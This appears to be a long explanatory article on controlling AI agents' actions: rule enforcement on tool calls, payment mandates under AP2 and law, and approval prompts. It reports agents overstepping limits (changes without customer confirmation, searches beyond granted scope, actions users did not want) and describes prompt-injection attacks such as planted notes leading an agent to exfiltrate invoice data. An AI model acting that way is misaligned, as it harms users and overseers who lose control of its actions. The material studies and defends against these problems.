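The call contains only a booking reference and a hold reference, so the software has to look up both fares before it can compare them. It shouldn't take them from the agent, because if the agent had misread the old price, the check would use the same wrong number. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that turns written policies into rules on tool calls, accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If a planted email convinces the agent that the user has approved a payment, the rule still finds no approval.

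The rule could also allow a change to a colleague's ticket, since none of its three conditions mentions whose booking it is. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes the same danger with payments, where an attacker changes the recipient but not the tool or the amount. Its system limits each permission to particular arguments and a number of uses, so a transfer to another account fails, as does a repeat of the correct transfer. It also has three outcomes, but it sends calls that the permissions don't cover to a second language model for review, so a company that wants a person to decide has to say so explicitly.

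*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules from the user's task, because writing them by hand for every request would be slow. The system blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, which involves summarising recent emails and sending the user the summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. At first the agent may only search for that one email. After the agent reads the list, the model proposes rules that allow it to read recent emails and post on Slack. The model later restricts the posts to the user's own account.

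A solver, a program that settles logical questions by fixed procedures, compares each new set of rules with the old one. The system adopts a narrower set automatically, but a wider set needs approval. If a planted instruction leads the model to add a rule allowing email to a stranger, the solver flags the change as an expansion. Only 6% of updates in tests needed approval.

### A perfectly enforced rule can be the wrong rule

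Suppose a company's travel handbook says, "Staff may rebook domestic trips at modest extra cost in the class originally booked," and somebody translated "modest" into a limit of 200 dollars and "class" into the cabin code on the ticket. The software will apply those conditions every time, but it can't check whether they match the handbook's meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this translation as an open research problem, because enforcement is only as good as the policy being enforced.

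Under the paper's criterion, mutual entailment, a translation is correct if the rule and the sentence permit exactly the same actions in every state the system can reach. A rule can therefore fail by being too permissive or too strict.

Software can calculate what the rule permits, but it can't directly check whether the rule matches the sentence, because the sentence has no exact meaning. It's unclear, for example, whether "modest extra cost" includes a 60-dollar baggage fee, or whether premium economy is the same class as economy. If a language model answers these questions, its answers are only probably right, and so is any conclusion about the match.

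The paper divides the remaining work into three problems. Grounding is the problem of defining terms that the sentence leaves unexplained, such as which data count as sensitive. Checkability is the question of whether restricting the form of the sentence and the rule could make comparing them reliable enough to use. Synthesis is the problem of developing translation methods that have a bound on how far the rule may depart from the sentence, and that can revise the rule as the task changes. The typed intent object helps with grounding, but only for terms that have a field.

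Yu and colleagues show what goes wrong in practice. They had a language model translate the policies of an airline and a retailer from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and they developed their method on a third policy for a telephone company. Three of the errors were quite different:

- The retailer's policy says to authenticate the customer first. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer was logged in, including the two tools that perform the login.
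- The telephone company's policy says to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, and would have refused 47 of 49 requests in tasks that the agent had completed successfully.
- The airline's policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified. The rule also refused upgrades to a better cabin on the same flights, which another part of the policy permits.

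Simple checks on the rules and the tool descriptions caught the first error. Such checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer. The researchers found the second error by replaying the rule against recordings of earlier work and counting what it would have refused. An employer could do the same with last year's rebookings, although a replay is better at finding rules that are too strict than ones that are too loose.

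The third error remained in the final rules, and the researchers found it only when they examined individual refusals. Their own hand-written rule for that sentence had the same error, so comparing the two sets of rules could not have revealed it.

### What rules on arguments prevent, and what they block

Most tests of such rules use AgentDojo, which gives an agent ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and plants hostile instructions in the material it reads. In Shi and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, when every proposed expansion was approved automatically, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. When a person reviewed the expansions, no attack succeeded. With a simpler defence that removed whole tools, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks, because the defence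 either blocked a tool that the task needed or allowed it with any arguments. Li and colleagues report that, with Qwen3-max, the share of successful attacks fell from 21.2% to zero and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 2 percentage points.

The cost can be much higher. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each of the four areas, translated it into three or four rules and measured both effects with a smaller open model:

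| Area | Successful attacks, without and with rules | Legitimate tasks completed when not under attack, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance, but those in office work and Slack are too large for that. The rules mostly checked whether the user had named the target of an action, such as the recipient of a message. This blocks messages to an attacker's address, but it also blocks legitimate tasks in which the agent has to find the recipient by reading. Such a rule would badly hinder a rebooking agent, since the employee never names a flight number. Conditions on price, cabin and route suit her task better because they still work for flights she doesn't know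 about.

Rules that a model derives from the user's request can fail when the request leaves out a detail. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking tasks with their smaller model, 5.6% of attacks still succeeded and legitimate completions fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Most of the successful attacks involved two requests, including one to pay a bill "like last month". That request doesn't name an account, so a rule derived from it can't limit the payment to the right recipient. Yu and colleagues tested only the automatic version of Progent, which competes with their own system, but this explanation fits the cases they traced.

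Their own rules had a gap too. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the rules let the agent send an attacker-prompted payment to someone the user had paid before.

Agents also break rules when nobody attacks them. In the airline test, 66.3% of the changes that an unrestricted agent made violated the policy, most often because it hadn't obtained the customer's confirmation. When the rules were enforced, 2.6% did. The agent also made far fewer changes, 116 compared with 353, yet it completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 39.2%. The gain on a single attempt could be chance, but it was clear when the agent had to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row. In the retail test, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% and the completion rate hardly changed. Refusing a change that breaks a rule can evidently help an agent when that change would have made the task fail.

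### Authority for subgoals and other agents

The rule for the Madrid trip applies to each call separately, so a series of permitted changes could still exceed the price limit in total.

A check that sees only the current call can't enforce a limit that depends on earlier calls. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review and direct customers to the selected version, but customers must never reach a version that nobody has reviewed. If the agent skips the review, it breaks this rule even though each step it takes is permitted on its own. The check can't detect the violation because the call that directs customers is identical whether or not a review came first.

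Agents get into such situations partly because they set their own subgoals. After a failure, an agent might replace "restore the service safely" with "get the service to respond" and drop the review. Zhu and Wang therefore check each new subgoal before the agent may act on it. A person first approves a structured contract for the whole task, which states the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden results, the available resources and any outstanding obligations. The main condition on a subgoal is then

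*K*(subgoal) ⊆ *K*(parent) ∩ *K*(task),

where *K* is the set of action sequences still permitted after what the agent has already done. A subgoal can give up some of its parent's options but can never add one.

The same holds when the agent passes work to another agent. The second agent's authority still comes from the original contract, and nothing it writes can extend that authority. If the travel agent asks a hotel agent to move the employee's room, the hotel agent could get access to that one reservation and part of the remaining budget, but not to her flight. If the hotel agent fails, the travel agent can make a new plan, but the plan has to work with what is left of the budget and can't drop an obligation such as telling the employee about the change. If the company changes its policy in the meantime, earlier authorisations lapse and the software has to check them again.

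Zhu and Wang tested this on 48 pairs of cases, each with a legitimate version and one in which the agent's plan drifted outside the contract. A plain list of permitted actions let the agent reach a forbidden result in 33 drifted cases. A stronger check, based on the agent's whole history and planned actions, prevented all of those results but still let 11 drifted cases through, mostly because the agent had widened its access to resources or relied on an outdated authorisation. The full method stopped all 48 drifted cases and let all 48 legitimate versions finish.

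The researchers constructed these cases themselves, so the results show that the method works as designed, but not how often agents drift in real use. Each case also had one person in charge and began with a contract already in structured form. For the Madrid trip, somebody would first have to translate the travel handbook into such a contract, with the difficulties that involves.

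## What proves that a person agreed to a purchase when nobody clicked?

Payment is the hardest everyday case for an agent without a screen. The shop, the buyer's bank and the card network each need to know whether the buyer agreed to pay, but none of them saw what she typed to her agent. An employer that limits its own agent avoids this problem because it both writes the rules and bears the consequences of mistakes.

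On a website, the checkout page gives the buyer a last look at the goods and the price, and pressing the button leaves evidence that she agreed. PayPal describes today's payment systems as tying authentication, authorisation and accountability to a user who is present at the checkout. When an agent pays through an API, the shop's record shows only that a program with access to the buyer's card sent a request. A credential limited to one shop and one amount reduces what the agent can spend, but it doesn't show what the buyer asked for.

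### Signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the click with digitally signed documents called mandates. Each mandate is signed with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify which key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Google created the protocol and gave it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. The version released at that time added support for purchases made while the user is absent, according to *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026).

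AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (for example, the digital wallet that holds the card), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one particular purchase.

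| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants; the agent's public key | The trusted surface, after the user approves | The merchant |
| Closed checkout | The merchant's own signed list of items and prices | The trusted surface if the user is present, otherwise the agent | The merchant |
| Open payment | A range of amounts, permitted payees, the agent's public key | The trusted surface, after the user approves | The credential provider, the payment processor and any network involved |
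| Closed payment | The exact amount, the payee and the card | The trusted surface if the user is present, otherwise the agent | The credential provider, the payment processor and any network involved |

A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the merchant's list, links the two closed mandates. The bank can therefore confirm that a payment belongs to a particular basket without seeing what is in it.

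The trusted surface is a screen where the user sees the mandate and consents to it, and AP2 forbids the use of a language model there. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary software to do all the checking.

If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs the list of items. The trusted surface displays the goods and the total, and the user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the basket, and the processor confirms that the token belongs to this purchase. Both then return signed receipts. The user has seen the final price, much as she would on a website, and AP2 notes that an ordinary online checkout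 can often serve the same purpose.

If the buyer is absent at the time of purchase, she approves only the conditions, which are set out in open mandates. The agent later signs closed mandates for the specific purchase with its own key, and the merchant and the payment companies check them against the open ones.

### Gold shoes for less than $200

AP2's documentation includes sample data for such a purchase. Suppose the employee, shopping for herself, types, "Buy the gold SuperShoes in my size if they drop below $200."

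1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate listing one pair of shoes and one merchant, and an open payment mandate with a maximum of 20,000 cents.
2. She approves both on the trusted surface. In the sample they expire after an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, which for a price watch could be weeks.
3. The price falls to $199. The merchant signs the basket, and the agent signs the two closed mandates.
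4. The credential provider checks the amount and the payee. The merchant checks that the product code is on her list.

The limit applies to the amount paid, so shoes at $195 with $10 for delivery would fail the check. A payment of exactly $200 would pass, although she said "below". The documentation defines the limit in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. Software that confused dollars with cents would be wrong by a factor of 100.

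The agent could also buy two pairs. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has a signed rejection of the first attempt. But AP2 leaves enforcement mostly to the ordinary software around the agent's model, and payment companies are allowed but not required to reject duplicates.

Now suppose that she wears a size 8 and a size 9 arrives. What the signed records show depends on where the mistake happened.

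| Where the 9 came from | What the records show | Who is in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant packed the wrong box | She authorised size 8 and the merchant's signed list has size 8 | The merchant, as in any mail-order dispute |
| The agent ordered a 9 although her mandate listed only an 8 | The product codes differ | The merchant, which should have refused the order |
| The agent put a 9 in the open mandate and she approved it | Everything matches | The buyer |

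The third mistake would be easy to make with AP2's sample mandate. The item's title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the size appears only in the product code, which ends in `womens_9_0`. If the trusted surface displayed titles without codes, she would approve the mandate without seeing a size. The merchant's list includes the size in the title, but she has left by then.

### What the signatures prove

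Valid signatures prove that someone with the right key signed these exact terms and that the purchase met them, but not necessarily that the buyer signed. Under AP2, the trusted surface can sign with a credential that a trusted issuer has given the buyer. The agent's provider can instead sign for the buyer after getting consent on its own screen. The sample mandate for the shoes uses a provider's key. Such a signature amounts to the provider's word that the buyer agreed, and in a dispute over its agent's mistake, the provider has an interest in the outcome.

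The signatures can't show that the buyer read or understood the terms. They also can't show that the agent understood her, because AP2 leaves open how the agent works out what she wants. AP2's documentation presents signed proof of intent as the answer to agents that "hallucinate" an incorrect purchase. That is a good answer for mistakes made after she signs, but a mistake made before then becomes part of the proof. The security chapter makes a more modest and more defensible claim that the conditions she signed limit the damage even if the agent chooses badly.

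AP2 requires the agent to restate its understanding of what to buy, which would help if the restatement included the size. The mandates have no standard field for her original sentence, so someone settling the dispute might never learn that she wrote "in my size". Keeping the sentence with the mandate would solve this, but AP2 keeps users' prompts private by design. AP2 specifies how to verify the records in a dispute, but not who should win or how long anyone must keep the records.

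### The order button in EU law

Under EU law, Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83) applies when a consumer places an online order that obliges her to pay. Directly before the order, the trader must show her the main features of the goods and the total price. The trader must also make sure that she explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. If ordering involves a button, its label may contain only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally clear phrase. Without a proper acknowledgement, the contract doesn't bind the consumer. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a case about a hotel booking, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, so the text around it can't make up for an unclear label.

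If the buyer is present, the trusted surface could have such a button, but AP2 doesn't prescribe its wording. The maker of the wallet or the agent would design the button, but the merchant would lose the sale if the wording was wrong. Google's Lee Campbell, quoted in Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, says the merchant also depends on the buyer's agent to present its goods and terms accurately, because the buyer now opens her agent instead of the merchant's service.

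If the consumer is absent when the agent buys, it is unclear when she places the order. If she does so by approving the open mandate, the total price isn't fixed yet. If the order comes later, when the agent checks out, no person is there to acknowledge the obligation to pay. In *Conny* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a trader needs this acknowledgement at the time of the order, even if the duty to pay depends on a later condition. That favours a properly labelled button on the open mandate, but the consumer in that case was ordering on the trader's own website. Courts have not yet tested whether a maximum price can replace the total price, or whether an agent can acknowledge an obligation to pay on a consumer's behalf.

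A cautious merchant could return AP2's `unresolved_constraint` error, which brings the buyer back to approve the final basket. But she would then have to be available when the price drops, which she wanted to avoid by using the agent. Since June 2026, an amendment to the directive has required an online function for withdrawing from a contract, but it leaves the order button requirement unchanged.

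### Authentication for an exact amount

EU payment rules create a similar difficulty. Article 97 of Directive 2015/2366 normally requires a payer who makes an electronic payment remotely to confirm it with strong customer authentication, which combines two independent factors such as a phone and a fingerprint. The authentication must be tied to a specific amount and payee. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 adds that the payer must know both, and that changing either invalidates the authentication code.

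A closed mandate that the buyer approves in person fits these rules well, since it names one payee and one amount. An open mandate allows a range of amounts and perhaps several payees. The agent later signs the exact figures with its own key, but the buyer doesn't authenticate again.

The rules may offer a way around this, because they exempt some payments, including small ones, and treat payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement differently from those the customer initiates. No one has yet tested whether a purchase like the employee's counts as her payment or the merchant's. The answer also affects her rights, because a payer can reclaim a merchant-initiated payment if she never authorised an exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected.

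Under Article 72 of the same directive, a bank's record that someone used a payment instrument, even if correct, isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. These rules still apply, though EU negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace them.

### Errors under US law

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without review by an individual. This describes the employee's shopping agent, so she can't escape the contract just because nobody clicked. The act's official comment treats such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. It also discusses the possibility of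 programs that learn and act autonomously, and leaves it to the courts to adapt the definition.

Section 10 lets an individual undo the effect of an error she made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. Someone who types 9 instead of 8 into a shop's chatbot should qualify if the chatbot places the order immediately. The employee probably wouldn't, because her own agent made the error and the trusted surface arguably gave her a chance to correct it.

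Another rule in section 10 might help her if the agent ordered a size that wasn't in her mandate. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can undo an error that the procedure would have revealed to the other. AP2's comparison of product codes looks like such a procedure, so a merchant that skipped it could lose the sale. But the rule covers changes and errors in a transmission between the parties, and a merchant could reply that the message arrived exactly as the agent sent it. Whether an agent's misreading counts as an error under section 10 is untested. If it doesn't, the ordinary law of mistake applies, which seldom releases a party from her own mistake unless the other side had reason to know of it.

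Payments lawyer Judie Rinearson, quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, says that credit card regulations currently protect against fraudulent purchases by agents. But if an agent has its owner's permission to buy something and orders the wrong size, the purchase isn't fraudulent.

### Who pays under the card networks' rules

Law firm FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that the rules that matter most for agents' purchases are already in the card networks' operating regulations, rather than in any statute or court decision about AI agents. But those regulations don't clearly cover an agent's mistakes. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution*, a Visa representative asks how a dispute would work if a customer requested a blue bag and the agent bought a black one.

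Visa's *Security and Trust* promises that customers can set limits, such as a maximum price, and that the network will check each agent's purchase against them in real time. According to Visa (2025), its Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants tell genuine agents from malicious bots, but a genuine agent can still buy the wrong item. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*, a software vendor's newsletter, reports second-hand that rules Visa added in April 2026 hold cardholders responsible for an agent's purchase as if they had made it themselves.

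Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a framework that lets users authorise and control what agents do for them. It works with AP2, and the FIDO Alliance (2026) is using both as starting points for common standards.

EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, published a draft framework for agents' payments in 2026. The draft focuses on lasting permissions, such as a monthly budget that an agent spends at several shops. Each shop can check its own purchase but can't see what the others have charged. EMVCo therefore proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where the companies involved could register what the customer authorised and look up the current state of that authorisation. The consultation closed on 30 September, and the draft isn't yet a specification.

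American Express has promised to bear some of the cost of agents' errors. Under its Intent Intelligence framework, the customer approves her instructions before the agent receives a token, which it exchanges for a payment credential. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the framework had no live integrations when the company published it in October. The protection against errors is also still planned. According to American Express's *The next generation of commerce*, it will apply to US cards and registered agents, and only when a purchase deviates from the intent the customer authenticated. She must first try to return the goods, and American Express may refuse a claim if her instruction was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice".

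If the employee approved instructions to buy an 8 and the agent bought a 9, she would have a good claim. If the agent had already put the 9 in the instructions she approved, the purchase would match them, and she would have to rely on the shop's returns policy or an ordinary card dispute.

TinyFish retells an example from lawyers at the firm Goodwin, in which an agent books a passenger a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller. The ticket meets every condition she set, but it is useless to her because she has only an hour between flights to clear customs and check her bags in again.

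## When should the agent ask for approval, and do people read what they approve?

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. If the passenger had seen that itinerary in a prompt before the agent paid for it, she might have noticed the one-hour connection. In the rebooking example, the flight from Lisbon to Madrid needs a prompt because the company's rule requires a person to approve international trips.

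The client, or a gateway that the employer runs, holds the call and shows the employee what the call would do. If she allows it, the software sends the call to the airline. If she refuses, the software returns her refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the model can look for another flight. Her approval should cover only the call she saw, so if the agent swaps the held seat for a different one while she is reading, the software has to get her approval again.

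### Questions from the server

The airline may need an answer from her too, such as whether she accepts a non-refundable fare. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes how a server gets that answer under the July 2026 version of the standard. The server ends the call by returning its question in a result marked "input required". The client shows the user the question, then resends the original call with her answer.

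Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) calls a server's question to the user an elicitation and allows two kinds, forms and links. A form can have text fields, numbers, yes-or-no choices and menus, and the client must let the user review and change her answers before sending them. Servers must not use a form to request passwords or payment credentials. They send a link for those instead, and the client must show the site's address and get the user's consent before opening it. For both kinds, the client must make clear which server sent the request and let the user decline.

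The client reports the user's response as "accept", "decline" or "cancel", where "cancel" means the user closed the window without choosing. Model Context Protocol suggests that a server offer alternatives if the user declines and ask again later if the user cancels. An airline that treated a closed window as a refusal might release a seat the user still wanted.

An acceptance doesn't prove that a person gave it. The client sends the answer to the server, and Model Context Protocol's *input_required* page warns programmers to treat that answer as untrusted. A badly built client could fill in "accept" by itself, and the airline would receive the same message as if a person had accepted.

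### Labels for risky operations

To avoid asking for approval of all six calls, the client must distinguish a search from a purchase, and MCP lets servers label their operations for this purpose.

| Label | What it indicates | In the rebooking example | Assumption if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The operation changes nothing | True for searching fares | It changes something |
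| `destructiveHint` | It may delete or overwrite, not just add | True for changing the booking, false for holding a seat | It may destroy something |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call has no further effect | False if a second call holds a second seat | Repeating it isn't safe |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties or content | True for a search across many airlines | It does |

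A client might use a server's labels to run a read-only operation without asking and to show a prompt before a destructive one. But the labels are only hints, and a server can mark an operation as read-only even if it deletes files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March post on the labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that many servers have none, that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious assumptions, and that most clients trust any server the user chose to install.

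Even an accurate label describes the operation, not the particular call. Changing a booking has the same label whether it costs $9 or $900, so the company still needs a rule on the amount. The risk also depends on what else the agent can do. Searching a mailbox is fairly safe unless the agent also reads a planted instruction and can send messages to strangers. A Model Context Protocol working group is considering whether servers should also be able to set labels while the agent runs.

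### How programmers answer the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for a task.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful reader would approve those too, so the 97% doesn't by itself show that people approve without reading. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

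Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

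The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from approval fatigue. The automated check stopped a constant share.

Asking the testers for approval in addition to running the automated check would hardly have helped. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

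The testers had nothing to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Someone whose own database is at risk may well read more carefully, so 13.6% is probably too low for the people who matter most. But the effect would have to be very large to close the gap between 14% and 89%. Low stakes also can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same at the beginning and end of a session.

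Anthropic's comparison of real use is weaker evidence. It covers only sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

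These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Programmers may keep manual approval because they are working on something delicate, and their group would then have more serious accidents however well they read the prompts. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. By 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

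### How often the automated check is wrong

The check assesses whether an action could do serious damage and whether the user has authorised it. The experiment tested it on blatant cases. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a harder test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. The check let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

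In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. One user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. An instruction to "sort out my trip" could similarly be misread as permission for an AI travel agent to cancel the return flight. This fits the tests by Ji and colleagues, in which auto mode barely increased the share of vague requests that the agent completed safely.

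Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a user who reviews every action carefully. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Whether auto mode's check is an improvement therefore depends on how carefully the person it replaces would have read, and it can more easily improve on someone answering her sixtieth prompt of the day.

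### Prompts that give people more to go on

The prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents and users' files. The user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever that script contains. Incident reports leave out the prompts that worked, so these numbers don't measure how often prompts fail.

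*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested better approval prompts independently of the companies that make the agents. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it would break the user's instruction.

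The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different screen. Each person had 12 requests to approve or deny, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
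| The description and the call's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of every step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction, named the file and recipient, and stated in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked this statement to the supporting steps, but the reader still had to judge whether the transfer was allowed.

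Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of arranging the same facts around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, people who saw that arrangement approved forbidden actions 7.9 percentage points less often, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. The researchers hadn't preregistered their analysis and call it exploratory. Even with the best screen, people approved about one forbidden action in four. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30, with or without the consequence statement.

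These volunteers were much more alert than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of the forbidden requests even with only a short description. The two studies used different people and different dangers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. It probably matters that the volunteers had nothing to do except review, and that half the requests were bad. A programmer rarely sees a dangerous command, and sees it in the middle of other work, so a good approval screen would probably help her less than it helped the volunteers.

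A better prompt also takes longer to read. The volunteers spent about twice as long on the consequence screen as on the short description and found the work considerably more demanding. A company can expect its staff to make that effort a few times a day, but not for every API call.

Applications can also prompt less often by applying each answer to similar future calls. Many offer "Allow once" and "Always allow", but "Always allow" usually covers the whole operation, whatever its arguments. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who permanently allows a file search so that the agent can find pricing data in a sales folder. The agent later uses the same permission to search the whole home directory without the user's knowledge.

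The researchers' system, ConLeash, offers narrower choices, such as searching only within the sales folder, and asks again when a call goes beyond them. On 50 recorded sessions with real agents, it detected 278 of the 291 calls that did so. In a study with 16 people, participants granted these limited permanent permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones in the conventional version, and 15 preferred ConLeash. The study was small, and the participants' preference doesn't show that they made good decisions with ConLeash. For the employee, an option such as "Always allow changes to this trip up to $200" would still be much safer than permanently allowing the agent to change bookings.

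### Decisions that suit a person

Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they do engage with some questions. A plan appears once, before the work begins, and describes the task in terms the user understands. She can tell whether she wants to fly on Tuesday evening even if she doesn't know what a particular command does. However, the rejection rate doesn't measure safety. Many users presumably reject plans because they prefer a different approach, and Anthropic gives no figures on how often they notice a dangerous step.

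Several products already request approval at this level. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the programming agent Devin stops for approval of its plan and again when it submits the finished code. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person edit a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. Editing helps in the common case where the agent has nearly everything right. The employee could keep the flight and change the seat without explaining the change in another message.

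Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so software still has to check the calls against the plan and the company's limits. Calls outside those limits are exceptions, the second kind of decision that suits a person. For example, the company couldn't foresee every visa problem, so its rule on international trips stops the call so that a person can find out about the visa.

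The agent should also ask for approval before steps that are hard or expensive to reverse, unless the plan already settles them. For example, it can search fares or place a seat hold that expires by itself without asking, but it needs approval to change the ticket unless the change is small enough for the company to accept an occasional mistake.

With these criteria, the employee gets one question about her trip to Madrid instead of six. The agent can combine the approval with the choice of flight she would have made on the website. "Which of these three flights should I book?" is also harder to answer without thinking than "Allow `change_booking`?", because there is no single button for yes.

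### A preview of the rebooking call

If a client followed the protocol's advice and showed the employee the call's inputs, she would see something like `XK4T9P` and `hld_7c21`, the references for her booking and the held seat. She could confirm only that the booking is hers. A useful preview has to look up what the references stand for.

| Line in the preview | What she sees | Where the software gets it |
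|---|---|---|
| Your request | "My Madrid meeting has moved to Wednesday, please rebook my flight" | Her own message, unedited |
| Old flight | Tuesday, Lisbon to Madrid, economy | The airline's booking record |
| New flight | Wednesday, 6:35 to 8:55, direct, economy | The airline's record of the held seat |
| Your meeting | Wednesday at 10:00, 65 minutes after landing | Her calendar |
| Cost | $90 more, charged to the company | Both fares, from the airline |
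| Not changed | Return flight on Thursday; hotel still booked from Tuesday night | The airline's and the hotel's records |
| If you change your mind | No refund on the new ticket, and the old one is gone | The fare conditions |
| Why you are being asked | The trip is international | The company's rule |
| Time to answer | Until 18:00; without an answer, your old ticket stays as it is | The airline's record of the held seat |

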